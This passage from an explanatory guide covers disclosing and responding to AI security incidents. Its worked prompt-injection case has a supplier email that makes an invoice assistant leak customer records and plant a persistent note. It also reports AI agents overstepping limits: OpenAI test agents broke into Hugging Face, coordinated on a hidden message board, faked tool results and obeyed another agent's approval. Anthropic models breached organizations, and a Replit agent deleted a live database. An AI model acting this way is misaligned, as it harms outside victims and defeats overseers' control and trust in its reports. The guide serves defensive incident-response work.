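| Evidence | 14 leaks in 50 trials before the fix. Afterwards the harness blocked every scripted attempt. |
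| Signs of an attack | Requests in the logs to unfamiliar addresses, especially soon after a customer lookup |
| Attacks known | None as of publication |
| History | Dates of the report, the fix and any later correction; the finder's name, if the finder agrees |

The line on what remains unfixed is easy to leave out because it makes the repair sound less impressive. Without it, a clerk may assume summaries of outside mail are now trustworthy. The line on known attacks needs a date because it may soon be wrong.

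Vendors of hosted products have the same reasons to publish advisories, even though their customers have nothing to install. According to CPO Magazine's *CISA and NSA Release "Best Practices" Guidance for Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Programs*, recent guidance from the two US agencies and partners in Japan and the Netherlands is for online service providers as well as software manufacturers. It covers assigning CVE identifiers and dealing with vulnerabilities publicly.

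An advisory becomes harder to write when a supplier has replaced a hosted model without telling anyone. The attack may simply stop working one day, and the version number that would normally mark the end of the danger doesn't exist. Dates have to take its place. The vendor should give the last day on which the attack worked and the first day on which it failed, and tell customers to treat the time between them as exposed. For the invoice assistant, the notice could say:

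> Until at least April 6, text in a supplier's email could make the hosted assistant send out customer records. The attack worked in 14 of 50 trials by that date and in none of 300 trials from April 9. The model's supplier changed the model between those dates, but the firm has not established that this change stopped the attack. Since April 21 the assistant's own software has blocked these requests, whichever model it uses.

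The notice sensibly doesn't call the new model a fix, since the next model could bring the leak back. If the firm had no software fix to announce, it should say so and state how often it repeats the test.

Deployers may also want to test their own systems. *Securing AI*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, observes that defenders can usually detect a vulnerability in traditional software without exploiting it, for example by checking a version number. This seems less true of machine learning systems, which tend to be more closely tailored to their users. The paper therefore argues that disclosures should tell users more than they do now and try harder to include working attacks.

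An advisory that printed the stranger's email would help attackers at least as much as deployers. In the invoice case, the fault is in the harness, so the maintainers can instead publish the scripted test with invented records and a receiving address on the deployer's own network. If the only weakness were in the model, no such substitute would exist, and the vendor would have to share its test emails privately with customers it could identify.

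### When a vendor stops answering

All of this depends on the vendors replying. On July 14, 2026, the AI security company Mindgard published a vulnerability in the code editor Cursor, 211 days after first reporting it on December 15, 2025. Mindgard said the vulnerability was still present in the latest version it had tested.

Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* describes a fault in Cursor that has nothing to do with a model. When Cursor opens a project on Windows, it searches for Git in several places, including the project's own folder. A stranger who supplies the project can therefore run a program of their choice on the developer's machine, with no click or warning. Cursor is responsible for the fix, and could stop looking for programs in folders that strangers can fill.

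Mindgard wrote to Cursor's published security address, followed up when no confirmation came, and then asked publicly for a contact. Cursor's chief information security officer eventually replied that an automation failure had kept the report out of its HackerOne process, and Cursor invited Mindgard to resubmit it. The report was closed as informative and out of scope. Mindgard objected, and HackerOne reopened the report, reproduced the problem and confirmed that Cursor had the details. Mindgard says its later requests for updates, including direct messages to Cursor's leadership, got no reply.

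This account includes Cursor's side only in the company's explanation about the automation failure and its decision that the report was out of scope. Cursor could argue that developers accept some risk when they open a stranger's project, since they often go on to run code in it, but that argument is weak if Cursor runs the program before the developer has decided anything. Mindgard also has a commercial interest in the story because it sells security testing for AI products, and it counts more than 197 new versions since the report in one passage but more than 70 in another. Neither point explains why a reproduced report would go unanswered for months.

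Publication gave attackers a simple method while no fix existed. CERT/CC warns that announcing a problem without a specific course of action can give attackers the advantage. Mindgard did suggest that administrators block programs from running inside project folders and that individuals open unfamiliar projects in a disposable virtual machine. Publishing after seven months was defensible because users could protect themselves and had no other way to learn that they needed to. The case for publishing every detail is weaker, since the precautions would have worked with a vaguer description. But a vague warning from a company that sells security tools would have been easier to dismiss.

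A finder in this position can also ask a coordinator to step in. If CISA had taken the case and first tried to reach Cursor on the day of Mindgard's report, its 45-day rule would have allowed it to publish from the end of January. With a notice from a public agency, readers also wouldn't have to judge a finder's motives.

### Fixed deadlines and faster attackers

A deadline gives a slow vendor a reason to act. Whether 90 days is still the right length depends on how quickly someone else will find the same vulnerability. AI tools have probably shortened that time.

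Suppose an attacker has a 2% chance of independently finding the fault in any week. Over a 13-week embargo, the chance is 23%. If cheap AI scanning raises the weekly figure to 6%, the 13-week figure rises to 55%, and the embargo would have to shrink to about four weeks to bring it down to 22%. These rates are invented, because nobody can observe what attackers find and keep to themselves. But the calculation shows why a deadline that made sense for human researchers may be too long when many people run similar models over the same code.

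Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026) reports that attackers can now use AI to turn a newly discovered vulnerability into a working attack within minutes. It also cites a March finding by the security company Mandiant that patches lagged behind exploits by an average of seven days. A typical embargo may still protect users, because this average can only cover vulnerabilities with exploits, and attackers never use most vulnerabilities. But for the vulnerabilities attackers care about most, the vendor may already be late when the embargo begins.

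OpenAI's *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) introduced the company's policy for vulnerabilities that its staff or AI systems find in other people's software. OpenAI contacts the vendor privately first and leaves the disclosure timeline open-ended by default, though it reserves the right to publish if, for example, it decides this is in the public interest. It expects its models to find more vulnerabilities, and more complex ones, which may take longer to fix properly.

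This policy is considerate towards volunteers who suddenly receive dozens of valid reports. It also helps OpenAI avoid a reputation for overwhelming open-source projects with deadlines that result from its own tools. But a vendor like the one Mindgard describes would have no deadline to meet, and users couldn't tell how long OpenAI had known about a weakness in software they run. OpenAI also wrote the policy in June 2025, before disclosures rose sharply in 2026, so the risk of somebody else finding the same fault was probably lower then.

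A fixed deadline with conditional extensions would work better than either extreme. The finder could offer 45 days, send a proposed patch with the report, and extend the deadline as long as the maintainers show progress. An AI company with a model that writes patches can reasonably do more of the repair than a lone researcher could.

A longer embargo also does nothing for deployers who are slow to upgrade. Attackers targeted Langflow again (the earlier vulnerability was CVE-2025-3248) within a day of its second advisory, long before most organizations would have installed a patch. An extra month of secrecy would have done little to close that gap. A stable release on the day of the advisory, or a workaround that deployers could apply in an hour, would have helped more.

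Vendors can plan as if attacks will begin when they publish the advisory. They can release it on a weekday morning when their customers' staff are at work, put the workaround first in the text, and keep someone available to answer questions for the next two days.

### Proposals for a clearinghouse

Much of the work in the invoice case consisted of finding the right companies and getting them to agree on a date. A clearinghouse would do this as a permanent service. The coalition behind *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* proposed one for AI flaws in 2025, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave made a more detailed proposal in August 2026 for jailbreaks. Their independent organization would have four functions:

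- It would accept reports all year from researchers and users whose identity it had checked.
- It would grade severity against a standard that all the leading developers had helped to write, with outside specialists checking the dangerous outputs.
- It would notify every affected developer and the relevant government bodies at once, under a limited embargo.
- It would help finders publish with credit afterwards, pay them from a fund supplied by the developers, and release statistics on how often jailbreaks occur and how long each model takes to fix.

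Common grading would remove a conflict of interest, because each company currently judges reports about its own product and has an interest in calling them minor. The statistics would let outsiders compare developers without relying on the developers' own claims. The proposal's weakness is that companies would have to agree to pay for a body that will sometimes embarrass them, and to accept its verdicts.

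The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with the voluntary help of AI companies and critical infrastructure operators. The administration launched it in July as Gold Eagle. It handles vulnerabilities in ordinary software, many of them found with AI tools, so it could take the report about the framework's sample, but it isn't designed for jailbreaks.

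Gold Eagle, the White House's AI cybersecurity clearinghouse, is meant to avoid wasting resources on scanning for or fixing the same vulnerabilities twice, a White House official told CNN (Gold, 2026, *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*). It checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, the platform CERT/CC uses to coordinate with vendors, according to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*. CISA describes Gold Eagle as a supplement to the private sector's own vulnerability programs. It can't order a company to fix anything, and at its launch the administration had not said how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

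That last omission leads to the most serious objection. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has worked on vulnerability disclosure for many years, told Cybersecurity Dive that a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities is "a juicy target for adversaries". An attacker who broke into it could learn about flaws in the software of more than a thousand projects and companies without breaking into each one.

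The objection applies to any coordinator, and to bounty platforms, which already hold many unpatched reports. A national clearinghouse would give attackers more to steal, and so would the jailbreak proposal, which includes securely hosting shared datasets for training classifiers. The danger depends mostly on how much the organization keeps and for how long. A clearinghouse could hold only the product, the type of fault and the contacts, while the finder and vendor exchange the attack details directly in encrypted form. But it then couldn't validate reports itself, and validating them is one of Gold Eagle's stated purposes. As a compromise, it could store the attack details until the vendor has reproduced the fault, then delete them.

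Moussouris thinks a clearinghouse that checked findings, removed duplicates and sent fixes to everyone affected would be valuable if it were well run. She wants the government to record a baseline now so people can later tell whether it helped. Other experts see less need for it. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships than put the Treasury in charge. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard expects most finders to keep going to vendors first and to use a clearinghouse for cases that need national coordination. Chainguard has its own coordination project, and IBM with Red Hat and the Linux Foundation have started others, so finders may soon need help choosing a clearinghouse.

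Companies also have to consider their legal position before they share anything. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises them to check whether the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 covers their participation. The act protects companies from some liability when they share information about threats and defenses, but it was due to expire on September 30, 2026, unless Congress renewed it. A contract with the clearinghouse might provide some of the same protection.

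Staffing may limit the clearinghouse sooner than any of this. Moussouris doubts that CERT/CC has the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports sent through VINCE could wait weeks or months before anyone reads them, which could use up most of a 90-day embargo. The finder in the invoice case should therefore keep writing directly to the firm and the framework's maintainers, and rely on the coordinator mainly for companies that neither of them can reach.

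## Responding when an AI system has been exploited or has acted without authorization

If a deployer checks its logs and finds the signs of attack listed in the advisory on the invoice assistant, it has an incident as well as a vulnerability. Customer records are already on the attacker's server, the assistant may still be running, and the deployer doesn't yet know how much data was taken.

NIST's Special Publication 800-61, the standard American guide to responding to security incidents, covers every kind of computer system. It used to describe a cycle of preparation, detection, containment and recovery, and review. Revision 3, from April 2025, replaces the cycle with the six functions of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover), which makes preparation part of general risk management. CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, also from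 2025, has the narrower purpose of helping AI companies and their customers share information about incidents voluntarily. OWASP and the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, have written guides specifically for incidents in AI systems. A small company could take its overall structure from NIST, its plan for sharing information from CISA, and the AI-specific steps from OWASP and CoSAI.

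During an incident, a plain sequence of steps is easier to follow than six functions. The company prepares, detects the problem, contains it, preserves the evidence, removes the cause, recovers, notifies the people affected and reviews what happened. Some steps overlap, and each differs in some way when the incident involves an AI model.

### Preparing for an incident

The company first needs a list of everything the assistant can reach, here the mailbox, the customer database, the web and its own saved notes. The list should record which credential the assistant uses for each one and who can revoke that credential. The assistant should have its own credentials. If it uses the clerk's login, revoking that login locks the clerk out, and nobody can tell from the database log which lookups were the clerk's and which were the assistant's.

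The company also has to decide what to log, because some of the evidence disappears within minutes. In *Beyond Predictable Paths*, Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) combine the views of 23 experts on what investigators need to know about a compromised agent. The most important item is the context, which is all the text in the model's input at each step, because an attacker's text may be there only briefly and leave no copy. They also want the runtime trace, including any reasoning the model wrote before acting, and the identity the agent used for each tool call. A version number is enough for memory and outside data that the agent can't change. Otherwise the log needs a full copy.

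Keeping these logs takes a lot of storage, and they will be full of customers' data. But deleting them early is also risky. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone notices a gradually planted attack. The logs should also be stored where the agent can't write, because a compromised agent may alter them.

Finally, someone has to have the authority to switch the assistant off at any hour, without first proving that it has done something wrong.

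### The first 24 hours of the invoice incident

Suppose the stranger's invoice arrives before anyone has fixed the assistant. Besides causing the leak, it makes the model save a note repeating the stranger's request, which the assistant will read in later sessions. The company's first day might go like this:

| Hours after the alert | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0:00 | A monitoring rule reports a web request to an unfamiliar address, seconds after a customer lookup. |
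| 0:10 | The engineer on duty turns off the web-request tool and stops new sessions. |
| 0:20 | The engineer revokes the assistant's credentials for the database and the mailbox. |
| 0:30 | The company phones the small firm that makes the assistant and asks it and the model developer to keep their logs. |
| 1:30 | Staff finish copying the context, trace, saved notes, settings and database log to separate storage. |
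| 3:00 | The trace leads to the email. Lookups returned 900 customers' records, and 340 of them left the company. |
| 4:00 | Managers and a lawyer hear what the company knows so far. |
| 8:00 | Staff quarantine the email and restore the notes and search index from the night before it arrived. |
| 14:00 | The firm supplies a harness setting that blocks lookups while outside mail is in the prompt. |
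| 20:00 | Tests on an isolated copy pass. |
| 23:00 | The assistant returns with new credentials, for summaries only. |
| 24:00 | The company writes to the 340 customers. |

The lookup and the web request were both permitted, so a rule that checks for failed logins would have missed the leak. The monitoring rule works because it checks the order of the calls. It also needs logs that record what an action meant. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of an agent using a website, where an investigator can use the entry "clicked the approve button" but not the position of the click.

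To contain the leak, the engineer disconnects the tools before closing the session. This stops the loss at once and lets the engineer copy the context. Telling the model to stop wouldn't be enough, because the stranger's text is still in its prompt and the model may still follow it. The engineer also has to revoke the credentials at the database and the mail provider, because deleting them from the assistant's settings would leave any stolen copies working. If the assistant had passed tasks to other agents, the engineer would have to stop those agents and revoke their credentials too.

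The company copies the evidence before cleaning anything, because the saved note it needs to remove also shows how the attack would have continued. It phones the firm early because it controls only part of the record. The model developer may delete its copy of the conversation on a schedule, and may be the only one who knows exactly which version of the model answered.

To remove the cause, staff have to find every place where the assistant could read the stranger's words again. These places include the mailbox, the notes and the search index, which stores passages that the assistant retrieves when they seem relevant to a question. Restoring the notes and index from an older copy would lose a few days of genuine notes. Deleting only the suspicious entries would keep the genuine notes, but somebody would have to recognize every entry the stranger influenced. The harness setting closes the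 route itself, at least until the firm finishes the lasting repair.

During the recovery, the company asks the firm to pin the model, which means requesting one fixed version instead of whichever is newest. If the model changed on the same night as the harness, nobody could tell which change had stopped the attack. A pinned model misses later improvements and the developer will eventually retire it, so the company should plan to retest and move to a newer version within a few weeks. The new database credential allows only the access needed for summaries.

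The company can limit its letter to 340 customers because its log of outgoing requests is complete. If the log had a gap, the company would have to assume that all 900 records had been sent out. Some laws set a time limit for such notices, which may start before the investigation is over, so the company needs to tell its lawyer about the incident on the first day. It can state in the letter what it doesn't know yet.

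The review takes place after the first day, once people have slept. Reviewers should find out why one prompt could contain both a supplier's email and the entire customer database, and whether anyone saw a warning earlier, because concluding that the model was fooled doesn't identify anything the company can change.

### An agent that exceeds its authority

In the invoice incident, an outsider exploited the assistant. An agent can also do harm without being attacked if, to finish a task, it goes beyond what its operator authorized. Pustozerova and colleagues describe these as different kinds of reporting, security and safety. Security protects an AI system from malicious outsiders, while safety protects outsiders from the AI system.

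Responders need to work out early whether the AI system was exploited or acted without authorization. If a stranger's text caused the harm, a new session without that text should be safe to run, and responders urgently need to find everywhere the text may have spread. If the agent exceeded its authority while doing its assigned task, there is no sender to block. A new session with the same task, model and permissions may do the same thing again, so responders should stop every copy of that setup until they understand what happened. They also need the agent's reasoning more than they would in an ordinary attack, and they should look first for victims outside the company.

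In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, which left Hugging Face dealing with an intruder while OpenAI dealt with its own agents exceeding their authority. The cybersecurity writer Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, asks why OpenAI shouldn't face charges under American computer-crime law. Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement before anyone knew whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive later said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

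A single incident can also combine both kinds. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that noted in its reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside its task, but went ahead after another agent posted a message giving approval. That message had no more authority than the stranger's invoice, even though it came from another of OpenAI's own agents.

### When OpenAI and Hugging Face knew

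OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether models can exploit weaknesses in software, with some of its usual safeguards switched off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

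| Date in 2026 | OpenAI | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. | |
| June 27 | A monitoring alert leads responders to an ExploitGym run. On-call staff advise that it needn't stop. | |
| July 5–7 | An outage reveals that agents have taken over an internal package service. OpenAI rebuilds it and resumes testing. | |
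| July 11–13 | | Agents break in over a weekend. Hugging Face cuts them off on July 13. |
| July 16 | | It publishes a notice without knowing whose agents they were. |
| July 17 | OpenAI asks, as a customer, whether the breach affected its data. | |
| July 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts a new investigation. | |
| July 20 | Responders find Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contact the company. | It confirms that it has already replaced two of them. |
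| July 21 | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible. | |

(The enquiry of July 17 is OpenAI's date. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts it on July 16.)

Hugging Face, not OpenAI, detected the attack. The alert of July 19 concerned separate activity inside OpenAI's infrastructure, and OpenAI came across the connection to Hugging Face while investigating that activity. By then, more than 11 days had passed since agents first regained internet access.

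OpenAI had several chances to find out sooner. The team that saw the message board in May and the staff who responded in June each knew part of what had happened, but the leaders handling the July 5 outage didn't know about the board or understand why it mattered. They treated the outage as a server compromise and responded soundly to that, taking the server offline, keeping a copy of its storage, revoking the agents' credentials and telling the software's developer about the vulnerability. But then they restarted the tests that had caused the problem, and agents were back on the internet within a day.

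Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI's two accounts of August 26 nearly agree. The technical report states that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response, and the summary on the company's website states that they should have.

The companies might also have made the connection a few days earlier if they had exchanged technical details. Hugging Face told OpenAI on July 20 that it had found the address of OpenAI's package service during its investigation. Neither company says when Hugging Face first noticed the address. If it was before OpenAI's enquiry of July 17, sharing a list of suspicious addresses could have revealed the connection then. CISA's playbook is meant to encourage this kind of exchange.

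### What each company contained

Hugging Face followed the usual sequence. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company closed the routes the attacker had used, rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and advised users to replace their access tokens. The company said it was still working out whether the attack had affected customers' data. According to its later technical timeline, which Schneier quotes, the only customer content accessed was five datasets, all apparently connected to the tests the agents were trying to pass.

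AI helped with both the detection and the analysis. Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the logs contained real attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, on its own machines. It estimates that this took hours instead of days, and the stolen credentials in the logs never left its systems. The outside reviewers at OpenAI had the same problem until OpenAI gave them a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without the cybersecurity filters. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face has since joined OpenAI's trusted access program for defenders. Any company that expects to analyze attacks with a model should test one on old attack logs beforehand.

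OpenAI was slower to contain its agents. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on July 19, and responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool.

In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that the agents had used for messages. OpenAI then blocked ExploitGym from running anywhere, cut the research environment's outside connections and rebuilt the affected systems. It also copied the files the agents had stored on an outside service before deleting them. Those files included the Hugging Face credentials, so if responders had deleted the files without copying them, they might have taken much longer to discover whom the agents had attacked.

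OpenAI took longer to stop using the model than to stop the test. It reported that it had shut down all work with that family of models by July 23, but it then found another saved version still in use and shut that down on July 29. A company needs a list of its models' copies and the models derived from them, just as it needs a list of its servers.

Two cleanup attempts were incomplete for reasons that apply to other incidents. On July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that earlier agents had left in shared storage, and used them to regain administrator access. The saved note in the invoice incident caused the same problem on a smaller scale. The rebuild of July 5 and 6 also erased the original message board, but agents had created another by July 8. OpenAI notes that it had trained some of these agents while the board and the internet access were available. They may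 have picked up habits in training that rebuilding a server does not remove.

### What outside reviewers could see

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to study the agents' behavior. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits.

The reviewers started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Later visits brought the total to about 1,300, which they believe cover the vast majority of the agents that used the main message board. On the third visit, they learned that a label on the board, which they had taken for the name of a project phase, was the name of an agent that handed out much of the work.

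Some of the review's limits came from the agents. Wijk and colleagues found that about 7% of the transcripts contained at least one faked tool result, so the record differed from what the agent had really done or seen. All the fakes they noticed were small tests, but better ones would have been harder to spot. Other transcripts had short gaps. OpenAI copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had gained enough access to alter it. The reviewers think tampering is unlikely but can't rule it out. Because there were more than a thousand very long transcripts, they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they describe as worse than a human researcher's.

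Other limits came from the agreement. The reviewers could ask OpenAI for data but couldn't collect it from the company's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the main model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. This was good containment, but it prevented them from repeating the agents' behavior under controlled conditions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report beyond the scope and terms of the work. The reviewers state that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

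The reviewers took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They stand by their findings, but admit that some of their decisions about drafting and redaction were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting reviewers in future.

The review's most serious limitation for anyone judging OpenAI's response is its scope. It covered seven questions about the models and what the agents did, but not how well OpenAI had investigated, whether its safeguards worked or whether its planned changes would help. The reviewers didn't see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims. The dates on which OpenAI's staff saw each warning, and their reasons for not acting, therefore rely on OpenAI's own account, though it also hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings. METR had proposed a broader investigation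 that would trace misbehavior back to particular training runs and examine whether the developer's fixes addressed the cause. It acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

### What changed afterwards

OpenAI's most useful change is that responders are now expected to pause the activity after the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system pages them at any hour. In June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, the on-call staff received a real alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Under the new rule they would have had to stop the test, provided that OpenAI had classed the alert as severe enough. OpenAI is therefore also defining severity and deciding who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

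The rule would also have helped on July 19. If responders had received the page within 30 minutes and paused the runs 30 minutes later, the agents would have stopped at about 13:03. They did not begin reading the stored secrets until about 14:43.

OpenAI now also requires a monitoring system to read the reasoning of its more capable models whenever they use tools in training or testing. OpenAI calculates that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. That estimate is encouraging, but it may not show how well the system would detect new behaviors, because OpenAI has since improved its monitors' ability to recognize the ones seen in this incident.

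Hugging Face made a smaller change of the same kind, so that a serious alert now reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The attack took place mostly on a Saturday and Sunday, which suggests that weekend cover had been weak.

### The Medicare and Anthropic cases

The Hugging Face breach came to light quickly because the victim was monitoring its systems. In another case involving OpenAI, a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, was accessed without authorization on June 18, 2026. OpenAI learned of the access in August and reported it to the Australian government on September 10, 84 days after it happened and between 10 and 40 days after OpenAI found out.

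OpenAI had contacted Hugging Face the same day it found the company's credentials. The comparison is imperfect, because Hugging Face already knew about its breach and could confirm the connection immediately, while a government agency may need a fuller explanation. But an organization that doesn't know about an intrusion needs an early warning more. A first message could have given the date and the name of the portal, and asked the agency to keep its logs, since logs from June might not have lasted until September.

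Anthropic disclosed breaches of its own on July 30, nine days after OpenAI's announcement. *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (Anadolu Agency, 2026) reports that two Claude models and an internal model broke into three real organizations during misconfigured tests. The earliest incident was in April, at least three months before the disclosure. One model also published a malicious package on PyPI, a public library of Python code, and the package ran on 15 systems.

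As at OpenAI, no outsider had directed the agents at their targets, and Pustozerova and colleagues put the two companies' incidents in the same category. The public package makes containment harder, though, because stopping the agent doesn't remove software that other people have already installed. Responders also have to get the package taken down, find out who downloaded it and tell them what it did.

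Developers can look for incidents like these before a victim reports them. When OpenAI reviewed older records after the July breach, it found that agents in unrelated training work had used other people's leaked Hugging Face credentials in May. After containing an incident, a developer should search its earlier runs for the same behavior, starting with any in which an agent reached a system outside the company.

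## Recording incidents so that others can learn from them

On the first day of the invoice incident, the company learned things that no advisory would contain. A rule about the order of tool calls caught the leak, and the stranger's request remained in a saved note. Other companies with similar assistants could use this information, but a vulnerability database has no obvious place for it. *Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024), for example, proposes a record with an identifier, the affected model and products, the type of weakness, its root cause, its impact and its severity. An incident record instead describes an event, including what harm occurred, who suffered it and when, how the AI system contributed, and what people did about it.

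Vulnerabilities and incidents don't always correspond. EchoLeak has a CVE identifier but no known victim. In July 2025, a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions not to make any. Kumar and colleagues record this as real data loss, although no attacker was involved.

An incident record can also show that a disputed weakness matters, because harm is an incident whether or not the weakness counts as a vulnerability. Ray, which is software for running AI workloads across many machines, had a function that accepted jobs without checking who had sent them. People disagreed about whether this was a vulnerability or a feature, so security scans left it out. *Threat Informed Defense to Secure AI* (Colter, Bendelac and colleagues, 2024) describes how attackers used the function over seven months to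 steal data and computing time, at an estimated cost to users of almost $1 billion.

### Four public and private logs

The AI Incident Database is a public archive run by a nonprofit project, the Responsible AI Collaborative. It held more than 1,200 incidents in November 2025, according to VCU's *The AI Incident Database* (2025). Editors attach news articles, court filings and other public documents to a short account of each event. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) tells editors to ask whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Editors normally exclude security demonstrations that harmed nobody. They record what sources allege and don't rule on who was at fault.

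The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) uses automation to monitor news reports of AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process in use since November 2024. A news service processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Language models then sort the AI-related events into incidents, which caused harm, and hazards, which could plausibly cause it. The OECD doesn't independently verify the articles. The monitor also stops adding articles to an event after four days, so later ones are likely to appear as a separate event. This works poorly for security incidents, whose causes often emerge slowly. For instance, the technical reports on the Hugging Face breach came out almost six weeks after the company's first notice.

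MITRE's AI Incident Sharing, which began in September 2024, is for organizations that don't want publicity. Anyone can submit an incident, and MITRE then considers the submitter's organization for membership. Members receive anonymized records in a standard format for exchanging information about cyber threats. IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident sharing initiative* (2024) reports that MITRE limited the number of required fields to encourage submissions. Even so, Longpre and colleagues found that MITRE's form has about twice as many required fields as the OECD's.

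The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) is closer to a catalog of weaknesses. Its older documentation defines a vulnerability as a general way a model fails, and a report as one example of that failure. For instance, AVID listed gender bias in one language model as a vulnerability and two measurements of it as reports. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* announces 277 new reports, drawn from CVE records, automated tests of language models and failures submitted by companies. AVID has stopped adding vulnerabilities until the field agrees on what an AI vulnerability is.

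| Log | Source | One entry | Who can read it | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public documents, checked by editors | An event with harm or near harm | Anyone | Finding similar cases and their sources |
| OECD monitor | News, sorted by language models | A group of articles about an incident or hazard | Anyone | Following what the media report |
| MITRE AI Incident Sharing | Organizations' own submissions | An anonymized incident | Members | Warning other defenders in confidence |
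| AVID | CVE records, test results, submissions | An example of a failure, with or without harm | Anyone | Choosing what to test |

The company in the invoice case would learn most from MITRE's log and could contribute to it without naming itself. The two incident logs based on public sources would probably miss the leak unless a customer, a journalist or a regulator made it public.

### Why an agent incident needs a sequence

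A report on an image classifier's failure can include the one picture it received and the one label it returned. An agent's failure is harder to record because the agent takes many steps toward a goal and chooses tools and data as it goes. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the combination of tools and data behind an incident may never have existed during testing. Every component may also have worked as designed, as in the invoice incident, so a list of components and versions would show nothing broken.

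The paper proposes 17 elements for a report. Several come in pairs, with one entry for what the design allowed and another for what the agent did. A report should list the tools available to the agent and the tools it called, with the arguments and responses. It should do the same for the agent's autonomy, and for the arrangement of agents if there were several. Comparing the paired entries is useful for repairs. If an assistant had permission to send email but never used it, the company may be able to remove that permission with little disruption.

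To help trace responsibility, the report should also include data provenance, which is where outside text came from, and the delegation chain, which is who or what started the task and passed it on. Without the delegation chain, investigators may not be able to tell whether a harmful instruction came from the user, another agent or a document. The report should state the trust boundaries too, meaning which sources and components the system was supposed to trust and how far.

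This scheme synthesizes expert opinion. The contributors commented on their own specialties and didn't necessarily endorse the rest, and the paper doesn't test the form on real incidents. It also doesn't specify which of the 17 fields should be mandatory. A small company couldn't easily complete them all, and an incomplete report is more useful to others than no report.

### A record of the invoice incident

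The company could share the following short version with other organizations and keep the full evidence itself.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Event | A stranger's email made an accounts assistant send out 340 customers' records. |
| Type | Attack from outside, with real harm |
| Task and delegation | A clerk asked for a summary of the week's invoices. The email added an instruction that the clerk never gave. |
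| Sequence | Read outside email; looked up customers; sent a web request containing their records. The assistant also saved a note repeating the email's request. |
| Tools available | Mailbox, customer lookup, web request, saved notes |
| Tools used | All four |
| Autonomy allowed and used | Lookups and web requests without a person's approval, in both cases |
| Identity | The assistant's own database account, which could read every customer record |
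| Trust boundary | Outside mail and customer records shared one prompt. |
| Detection | An alert for a request to an unfamiliar address, seconds after a lookup |
| Response | Web requests off within 10 minutes; credentials revoked within 20; note removed within 8 hours |
| Safeguards that failed | The harness checked whether each tool was permitted, but not the combination. |
| Related vulnerability | The CVE identifier for the framework's sample application |
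| Unknown | Whether the attacker has used or sold the records |

Another company can act most directly on the sequence entry. It can search its own logs for the same three actions in the same order, even if its assistant uses a different model and reads support tickets instead of invoices.

The shared record leaves out the email's text, the customers' names and the attacker's address. Pustozerova and colleagues include authentication tokens among their elements because a token can show which account performed an action. In a shared record, a label such as "database account 1" identifies the account without giving readers a working credential.

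### What a detailed report can give away

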